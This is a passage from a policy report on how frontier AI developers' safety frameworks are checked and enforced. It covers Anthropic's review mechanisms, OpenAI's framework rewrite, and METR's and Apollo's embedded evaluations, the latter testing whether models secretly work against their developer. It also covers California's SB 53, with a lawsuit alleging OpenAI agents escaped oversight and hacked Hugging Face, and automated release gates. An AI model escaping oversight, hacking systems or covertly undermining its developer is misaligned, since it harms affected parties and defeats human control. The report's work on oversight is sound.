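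Outsiders also have little basis for holding Anthropic to a voluntary delay. Anthropic sets the standard, decides in January whether it has met it, and could resume earlier without breaking a commitment. OpenAI was also holding back a model that autumn, which may have made waiting easier. A delay would be harder if a competitor were about to overtake Anthropic.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's actions first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", and he doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't. One delay isn't enough to show how often it will. If Anthropic wrote down what it had required of itself this time, it would have a rule to apply to the next model.

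### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was revising its Preparedness Framework, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that outside organisations would take part. It isn't clear how much OpenAI intends to change. The Free Press Journal describes a rewrite, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says the company is looking to "evolve" the framework.

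It is also unclear who is rewriting OpenAI's framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI dissolved the group responsible for the framework shortly before starting to rewrite it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to use the old risk levels and has not used the rewrite as an excuse to put off an inconvenient classification. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The previous model in that line had been rated High.

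OpenAI seems not to have published the new framework by the end of November, but it has adopted stricter practices in the meantime. In its statement of 18 November, OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also trains frontier models without live internet access.

These practices may well be safer than what the old framework required, but they are also easier to reverse. OpenAI could drop a review stage that exists only in a blog post without revising its framework or publishing a redline. Including the stages in the new framework would make any later weakening of them visible.

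Nobody can judge the rewrite until the text appears, but the first thing to check will be the safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI now has models at that level, so any change to these safeguards affects a duty that already applies. If OpenAI loosens one, it should show evidence from Astra or GPT-6 Cyber that the safeguard was unnecessary or that something else works better.

### What outside trackers catch

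Outsiders can compare versions of a company's framework themselves instead of relying on its changelog. Zhu's collection of public versions lets researchers compare frameworks across companies and years, and see changes that a company describes as minor. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, so the graders noticed that both companies had replaced firm commitments with "may". Journalists can also track a single promise across versions, as Obsolete did.

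Comparing texts works best for small edits. Software can find within seconds a deleted sentence or a "will" changed to "may", if someone saved the earlier copy. This matters most when a company edits a web page without giving it a new version number.

Software is less good at identifying which edits matter. When Anthropic corrected the mistyped deadline in its Roadmap, a text comparison would have shown the date moving from 15 to 30 September. That looks like a two-week postponement, but the company had already set the later date in May. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline marks nearly every line and hides the few changes that matter most. Anthropic's changelog entry for that version doesn't help much, because it consists of two sentences and a link to a separate explanation.

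When a company rewrites its framework, a list of its commitments is more useful than a list of changed words. The person keeping the list would record each commitment in the old version and what became of it in the new one. For version 3.0, the list would show that the ASL-3 protections stayed, security against state-backed thieves became a recommendation, and the nuclear category disappeared. Tracing commitments takes judgement, so two people should do it separately and compare their results.

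Trackers who compare versions of a company's framework can't detect a change in how the company interprets it if the wording stays the same. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a sentence that hadn't changed. Trackers also can't see the redacted parts of Anthropic's Roadmap, or tell whether staff have stopped following a rule that is still in the text. Finding that out requires access to the company's records and staff.

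## Who checks compliance and what the law adds

A company's own staff have the easiest access to its records, so most compliance checks start inside the company. Outside checkers are more independent, but they usually see only what the company agrees to show them, and if they find a breach, they can only publicize it. California can now also demand documents and sue.

### The checks in Anthropic's policy

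Anthropic's policy provides for five kinds of check:

| Checker | What the checker sees | Who chooses the checker | What becomes public | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk assessments, major contracts, staff reports of breaches | Anthropic | Risk Reports, with redactions | The officer deals with the report |
| Staff who report a breach | Their own work, and a full or lightly redacted Risk Report | Any staff member can report | Anthropic may announce serious cases | Anthropic must investigate and correct it |
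| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and internal feedback; the board also gets summaries of reported breaches | The Trust helps to choose directors | No duty to publish | No set response |
| Procedural reviewer, about once a year | Not specified | Anthropic | No duty to publish | No set response |
| External reviewer of a Risk Report | The report with almost no redactions | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | A written review | The reviewer can criticise but not stop a release |

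The Responsible Scaling Officer has the widest role. The officer helps approve models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, decides what unclear passages mean and receives reports of breaches. Having one person clearly in charge is useful, but the officer may end up investigating a decision he or she approved. If Anthropic had a dispute over its policy's wording, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the officer would decide which reading was right.

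Anthropic's reporting channel partly addresses this conflict. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can send the report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic has to investigate promptly, record what it finds and protect whoever reported the breach from retaliation. Every quarter it tells the board about all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate, so directors could notice if managers keep dismissing the same complaint.

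If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board. It "may" also tell others, including the public, but it doesn't have to.

The board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Both must approve the report only when Anthropic concludes that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and a major part of its case for going ahead is that its own models add little to that risk. A veto is sensible here because almost any developer could make the same argument by pointing to its competitors.

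### Checking the steps and checking the conclusion

The yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and sent it to the board, but wouldn't judge whether the report's conclusion was right.

Such a review is still worth having. With the right records, an outside reviewer could have found Anthropic's late and swapped tests in 2024, and the public wouldn't have had to rely on the company to admit them. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish the review, and the policy doesn't say how the company must respond to a bad one. Publishing a one-page list of the commitments checked, with the result for each, would let outsiders use the review.

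An external reviewer of a Risk Report judges its conclusion as well as its evidence, reasoning and redactions. The reviewer must keep confidential material secret but can otherwise publish any criticism. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there. It also aims to avoid teams that depend entirely on AI companies for their income, though the policy doesn't specify who pays for a review.

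Anthropic must get one of these reviews only if its Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its AI R&D threshold, and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but under a literal reading of the rule this may not make a review compulsory, because the rule depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold and the announcement concerned future models.

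The Trust can get around this by requesting a review of any Risk Report. It had not done so for the August report by the time of publication, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic still had METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio review parts of the report.

### What METR found in the February Risk Report

METR's review of the February 2026 report is a good example of what an outsider can find with proper access. It covered one section, in which Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

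The official review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. According to METR, the supplement included an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. The team could talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR also knew the company's evidence from its earlier review of Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026).

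Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on the survey, which 16 employees answered. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR found several problems:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1 per cent, and only the second view supports a claim of very low risk.
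- **The wording may have steered people.** The introduction told staff that Anthropic would use their answers to rule a higher risk level in or out. A heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- **Anthropic queried only the worrying answers.** Five people first chose a higher option, and the company contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think that it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
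- **The report miscounted one reply.** Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also found gaps in the argument. Anthropic had ruled out only full automation of AI research, but models that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously. The company also used AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, without explicitly justifying that choice.

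METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have passed a purely procedural review with that report, since it had run a survey and written up the results.

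The review had a modest effect. It came too late to influence the model's release, whatever its findings, but Anthropic planned to correct the statement about the survey. METR wrote a second version of its review to account for the correction, though it still recommends the original, which assesses the report as first published. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option below 1 per cent.

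Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the whole review, but it didn't use that right or make any redactions. METR was free to tell people that it was working on the review, which would have made a veto embarrassing. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact parts of a review but not block its publication.

METR has also tried this kind of review across several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they used internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to the report's conclusions. Readers can learn from a short statement like this whether the redactions matter without seeing what was removed.

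### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to a much closer check, in which a team of outside evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

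An outside reviewer who receives a document can miss whatever its writers didn't know or left out, but someone who works on site might hear about a skipped step in casual conversation.

Anthropic reported its first progress on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* suggests it has kept a good part of its promise. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

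The publication terms are better than they were for the February review. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, so hard bargaining or bad publicity may have influenced the final terms.

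Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider moving SecureBio up after that review.

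METR's team also works under binding confidentiality agreements. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the six evaluators from asking the rest of METR for help with a confidential finding.

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. On independence, he cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports cover relatives, partners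 and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building.

He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the loss of its veto addresses part of his criticism, but the question of authority remains. Amodei and Anthropic have both compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect. Unlike a bank, which can't choose or dismiss its examiners, Anthropic chose METR, and METR can't order it to do anything. The six evaluators can therefore make a breach much harder to hide, but Anthropic still decides whether to correct it.

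### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader second assessment is not yet settled |
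| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assessment has the clearest method. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposed that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them in public. At OpenAI it will test four claims:

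1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developer.
2. Models don't do so even in demanding tests.
3. They haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did plan something of this kind, its reasoning would give it away.

Readers can tell what has gone wrong by seeing which claim failed. For example, if the third claim were false but the fourth held, OpenAI would have a badly behaved model but could still catch it.

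OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition could seriously weaken a compliance check, because drift often leaves few written traces and staff may be the best source on it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team routinely ignores a certain alert and Apollo couldn't establish this from the logs, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then write that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had reported. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

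thezvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI has chosen credible partners, but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessments are short, the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which came first in the list of tasks in Amodei's proposal. Mikita Balesni, who used to work at OpenAI, recalled outside auditors haggling over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised them far more.

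The criticism is fair, although these are only the first agreements. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The programme probably meets that pledge, which is much easier to keep than a pledge of ongoing, employee-like access. The simplest way for OpenAI to close the gap would be to let one of the four check whether OpenAI staff kept a single commitment from the Preparedness Framework.

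### How SB 53 makes a broken promise a legal matter

None of these checkers can penalise a company. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives the state that power. The law came after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the law's approach as "very light-touch".

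Under California's SB 53, a company must follow the safety framework it writes and publishes. In principle, a company that promises to test its models before release and then doesn't has broken the law. The Attorney General can sue a company that departs from its framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

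SB 53 also strengthens two checks that companies had set up voluntarily. Employers may not retaliate against employees or contractors who report catastrophic risks, and they must provide an anonymous way to report. Because the law requires this reporting channel, a company can't drop it by changing its own policy.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. A developer with poor monitoring could miss an incident and so never have to report it.

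The law's main weakness is that nobody routinely checks compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify it. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI was arguing against copying the law nationally, so it had a reason to stress the flaws. But California's first big case against a frontier developer did begin with an incident already in the news.

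How well SB 53 works will depend partly on decisions that California is still making. In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer and colleagues list some of these, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and argue that this will require more people in California who can evaluate AI systems and assess companies' claims. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the report works at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but their moves also illustrate how few independent experts there are.

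The choices matter outside California too, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. At the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). METR cannot issue subpoenas and has to negotiate for what it sees.

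On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint also claims that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as calling the attack one of 80 known incidents. He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

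OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, and said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case may not test SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two older, more general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still use SB 53 in its argument. But the state doesn't need SB 53 to claim that OpenAI misled people.

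The general laws may also give the state stronger remedies. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. For a company of OpenAI's size, that could cost far more than a $1 million penalty.

If the deception claim succeeds, companies will have to be more careful about everything they publish on safety. A statement in a blog post or a voluntary framework could then count against a company in court, even if it isn't in the document the company wrote for SB 53.

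### One document for the law and another for ambition

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their voluntary framework separate from the document they use to meet legal requirements. Anthropic writes in its policy that it wants the RSP to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and it uses separate documents where the law requires something more or different. The RSP also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds.

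Keeping a safety policy voluntary lets a company revise it as it learns more without checking every sentence against a statute. It also lets the company set goals that it might miss. Anthropic would probably publish fewer or easier goals in its Roadmap if missing one could lead to a lawsuit.

The drawback is that readers may not know which promises have legal force. If Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, it would break the RSP's six-month limit. But if its legal document contained no such limit, the Attorney General might have no case under SB 53. A company could also move its strictest promises into the voluntary document and leave only what it is sure to do in the legal one. It would still get credit for the strict promises, with much less risk. Companies could prevent this confusion by marking which commitments in the voluntary framework also appear in the legal document.

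Enforcement could also make the promises vaguer. Once a broken promise can cost a company money, its lawyers have a reason to prefer a promise to test "regularly" over one to test "every six months", even if staff still test twice a year.

The argument is plausible, but the timing of past changes suggests that enforcement is at most one cause. Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in March 2025 and narrowed its security standard that May. In August, xAI replaced a firm commitment to outside testing with "may". SB 53 was still a bill in September, so the companies were loosening their wording when the main penalty for a breach was bad publicity. Anthropic gave competition, not the law, as its reason for the much larger rewrite of February 2026.

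A penalty of up to $1 million per violation also gives a frontier developer little reason to rewrite its policy. The possible loss of profits in the OpenAI case is a much stronger reason, so companies may become noticeably more cautious in their wording if California wins.

The state can counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail, one of the choices Singer and colleagues describe as open. If every framework had to state how often the company tests, who approves a release and what result would stop one, "regularly" would no longer be enough. The company could still choose lenient numbers, but outsiders could compare them with its competitors' numbers.

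## Turning written commitments into automatic checks

Software can check a rule that depends on a date or a number. A simple program can reliably compare two dates every night for years, a dull task that people skip under deadline pressure. A failed check also has to have a consequence, such as blocking a release, or staff can ignore it as easily as the written rule.

Anthropic's old rule on repeating evaluations is a good candidate for an automatic check. From October 2024, the company had to run a full round of tests when a model's effective compute had risen fourfold or when six months of other improvements had built up. Anthropic has since dropped the rule, but its two numerical thresholds make it easier to automate than most of what replaced it.

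### From clause to release gate

The rule first needs an owner who decides what its words mean in practice. Anthropic wrote that it would "routinely" check whether a model needed a full assessment, which should "ideally" finish within "about a month". A program can't test any of these terms. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the word "routinely" and called for a firm promise of a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they didn't understand the objection. Anyone turning the rule into code would have had to replace the vague terms with exact ones, such as "every night" and "30 days".

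The owner must also decide when the six months begin. If a round of tests takes six weeks, counting from its start instead of its end makes the next deadline six weeks earlier. When Anthropic finished its tests three days late in 2024, it found that its policy had defined the interval ambiguously.

Software can help write the first draft of these checks. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn policy documents into rules with conditions, exceptions and required evidence. The results closely matched rules that people had extracted. But if a policy is ambiguous, an accurate translation will be ambiguous too, so the policy's owner still has to decide what it means.

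Next, the company collects the evidence the program needs: the date of the last full evaluation, the model's effective compute at that point and the latest estimate of its effective compute. Ideally the testing and training systems record these values automatically, because people can mistype a figure or forget to update it.

The test itself is short:

```
gate = CLOSED        (unless a line below opens it)

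months = months since the last full evaluation finished
growth = highest current estimate of effective compute
         / effective compute at the last full evaluation

if months >= 6, or growth >= 4, or the officer asks for an evaluation:
    status = DUE
else if months is missing or growth is missing:
    status = UNKNOWN
else:
    status = CURRENT

if status = CURRENT, or an approved exception is still in date:
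    gate = OPEN

save the values, status, gate, any exception and the time in the log
```

The policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer call for a full assessment at any time, so the test also checks whether the officer has called for one. The officer can close the gate at any time, but nobody can open it early without a recorded exception.

This version is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which allowed about a month for the tests. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes three settings for an automatic check: "monitor" only records a failure, "warn" also alerts someone, and "block" stops the process. To keep the month, a company could set the check to warn for the first 30 days that the status is DUE and block after that.

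The gate works only if it controls the systems staff actually use. If a team can release a model or start the next training run by another route, the gate may be logged as closed while work continues.

Sometimes there is a good reason to go ahead anyway. An exception should include the model, the reason, the person who approved it and an expiry date, so that the gate closes again without anyone having to remember it. The approver should be outside the team waiting for the release. In 2024, Anthropic could have recorded a three-day exception to improve its elicitation, and the public would have had a record from before the deadline instead of an explanation afterwards. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes a machine-readable format for rules on AI agents that includes time-limited exceptions.

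The log would also give researchers the data on drift they lack. A few years of entries for one rule would show how often staff met it, how late they were and how often managers renewed exceptions. Frequent renewals would be an early sign of drift.

### When a value is missing or disputed

Software needs an instruction for every case, including the awkward ones:

| Months since last evaluation | Growth in effective compute | Status | Gate without an exception |
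|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5x | Current | Open |
| 6.1 | 2.5x | Due | Closed |
| 3 | 4.3x | Due | Closed |
| 3 | Missing | Unknown | Closed |
| 7 | Missing | Due | Closed |
| 3 | 3.7x or 4.2x | Due | Closed |

Keeping "unknown" separate from "due" is useful, although both close the gate. An unknown status may only require someone to find a number, which is much less work than a new round of evaluations.

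A missing value can easily open a gate by mistake. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free program that tests whether data meet a set of rules. If a rule refers to a value that doesn't exist, OPA returns "undefined" rather than "false". One sample policy in its documentation denies a request by default but allows it if the list of violations is empty. If a team copied this pattern and defined growth of at least 4 as a violation, a missing growth figure would leave the list empty, and the gate would open despite the default.

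The safer version opens the gate only if growth is below 4 and fewer than six months have passed. If either figure is missing, the gate stays closed by default.

Disputed values are harder because effective compute is an estimate. Anthropic planned to calculate it from a model's performance on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Suppose a model has improved as much as six times the training compute would predict in coding, but only three times in science. If *w* is the weight given to coding, one reasonable way to combine them is:

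growth = 6^*w* × 3^(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, growth is about 4.2 and the evaluation is due. If coding gets a weight of 0.3, growth is about 3.7 and the evaluation is not due. Neither choice is obviously wrong, so the company should set the weights before it sees the results.

If people still disagree, the pseudocode uses the highest estimate, which gives the team that wants to release the model a reason to settle the dispute quickly. If the pseudocode used the lowest estimate, that team would benefit from leaving the dispute open.

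Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' demonstration contains a similar discrepancy. They ran automatic fairness checks on a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 people. One check required the ratio between outcomes for men and women to exceed 0.80. The results table gives 0.818, which passes, but a more detailed breakdown gives 0.787, which would fail. The two figures may come from different data or definitions. A log that stored only "pass" would have hidden the difference, so it should also store the value and how the software calculated it.

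### Tools from AI safety and IT compliance

Inspect, free software that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024, is already in use in AI safety. It lets testers assess specific abilities of a model and produce a score, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. The institute's *Inspect* documentation lists components for writing prompts, giving models tools and grading answers, sometimes with another model. Because testers write the evaluation as code, a second team can run the same test on the next model.

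The UK AI Security Institute says over 50 people have contributed to Inspect, including staff at frontier AI companies and other safety institutes. In the example, Inspect could run the evaluation and supply the scores, but the company would need other software to determine when the evaluation was due and to block the release.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) could decide whether an action meets a written commitment. Companies use it in IT to decide, for example, which servers may be reachable from the internet. Rules written for this kind of software are called policy as code, which *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) defines as machine-readable policies that people can version, test and enforce with software. OPA only returns a decision, so another program has to carry it out.

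There is much less experience of using policy as code for AI. *ArGen* (2025) described its application to the behaviour of AI models as largely unexplored. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice, including with automatic release gates. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic working conditions. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so their selection isn't definitive, but the shortage of realistic tests fits what *ArGen* reports.

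The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a standard format for recording security rules and whether a system meets them. NIST developed it to replace compliance documents that people write and check by hand. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) compares it to the shipping container, because different organisations and tools can pass on information without reformatting it.

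OSCAL has separate models for the different stages of compliance. For the evaluation rule, a company could use them like this:

- A catalogue contains the rule.
- A profile selects the rules that apply to a particular model.
- An assessment plan sets out how and when to test them.
- The assessment results record the values and the outcome.
- A plan of action lists what staff still have to fix.

*Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) explains that a rule in OSCAL can contain adjustable values such as a review interval. The company could therefore change "six months" to "three months" in one place. But OSCAL describes the assessment tasks for people to read, so software such as OPA still has to run the test.

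OSCAL could also reduce the duplicate work of following several frameworks. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues point out that one file can refer to the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 at once. They had to add 16 properties to make the format work for AI, including one for the reason behind a threshold. NIST (2025) is also adapting its security controls for AI systems and their developers.

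Getting the data into this format may be the larger job. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) notes that older industrial systems rarely have the structured records that some OSCAL tools rely on. AI companies have newer systems, but they may keep test results, training records and approvals in different places. Anthropic plans to centralise its logs of all critical AI development, which would make checks like this much easier.

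Software can also generate part of a model's documentation. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that most teams write compliance reports by hand, so an auditor who asks for proof may get evidence that is six months old. Their tool collects evidence while a model is training. It records the software versions and hardware, and computes digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model so that a later reader can tell whether either has changed.

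A company could use this method to fill in the factual parts of a system card, such as test dates, scores and the exact model version. Its staff would still have to explain what the scores mean. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried their tool on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging model, both far simpler to document than a frontier model. The first author works for the company that makes the tool.

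| Tool | Job in the example | Where it comes from and how far AI safety uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Runs the evaluation and records scores | Built for AI safety and in use there |
| OPA | Tests whether an evaluation is due | Borrowed from IT; uses in AI are mostly experimental |
| OSCAL | Stores the rule, the evidence and the result | Borrowed from IT security; extensions for AI are at the proposal stage |
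| Generated documentation | Fills in facts about the model and its tests | Prototypes from machine learning and IT compliance |

### Safety cases that respond to new measurements

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can go out of date as soon as a fact it relies on changes. In a dynamic safety case, staff link each claim to measurements that could undermine it. When a measurement crosses a set limit, software flags the claim and everything that depends on it.

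The idea comes from safety engineering. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits it to Denney and colleagues, who wanted to keep a safety argument valid throughout a system's life. It also describes later methods. In one, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy identify what could go wrong during operation and link each problem to the claim it would call into question. In another, a different team uses counts from a running system to update the probability that a claim is true, then recalculates the overall risk.

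Suppose a company claims that its filter misses at most 1 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. Its earlier evidence carries as much weight as a test with one miss in 200 requests, or 0.5 per cent. It now plants 300 new requests, and the filter misses six. In a simple Bayesian update, the company adds the two together:

(1 + 6) / (200 + 300) = 1.4 per cent

The estimate is now above the limit, so the software flags the claim about the filter, the claim that users can't get dangerous help from the model, and the conclusion that the model is safe to release. It doesn't flag the argument about theft of the model's weights, because that argument doesn't depend on the filter. Staff can see where to start without rereading the whole document.

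They still have to decide whether the six requests all used a new trick that the company can block the same day, or whether the filter is failing more generally. The result also depends on how much weight they give the old evidence. If the earlier tests had counted for 2,000 requests with ten misses, the same update would give about 0.7 per cent and raise no flag. The lack of a flag would be a problem if attackers had just found a new method, because the old evidence would then be less relevant than its size suggests.

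*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists practical obstacles to using dynamic safety cases for AI. A running system can produce more evidence than people can handle, it's hard to revise an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and there are no common standards or robust tools. A company could start by automatically checking a few claims whose failure would matter most, such as the claim that its filters are switched on.

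### How much time or error automation saves

The claims about savings are stronger than the evidence for them. Iorga and Nguyen say OSCAL makes audits faster, cheaper and more accurate, but they work for NIST, which develops it. MeriTalk quotes Iorga, who directs the programme, as saying that one design goal was to "compress months of audit into minutes", but an audit also includes work that a file format can't speed up, such as questioning staff.

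Cilla Ugarte and colleagues cite the most specific figure, a fall of 40 to 70 per cent in compliance costs, from another publication. It concerns technology for regulatory compliance in general, and they don't explain how the figure was measured or what the comparison was, so it is not a sound basis for estimating savings at an AI company. Their own tests show that the tool can find a failed check, but they don't compare its speed or accuracy with a person's.

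Anthropic's four shortfalls from 2024 give a rough idea of which errors automation could prevent. A program could have warned staff that the late evaluations were coming due. It could also have found the substitution by comparing the tests staff ran with the ones named in the policy. If the testing software had recorded how many attempts the model got and whether it could reason before answering, a check could have found the missing elicitation techniques.

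The missing test of the safety buffer would have been much harder to catch, because a program can't tell from a score whether the test behind it was suitable. At most, the program could have required a document explaining how the tests established the buffer.

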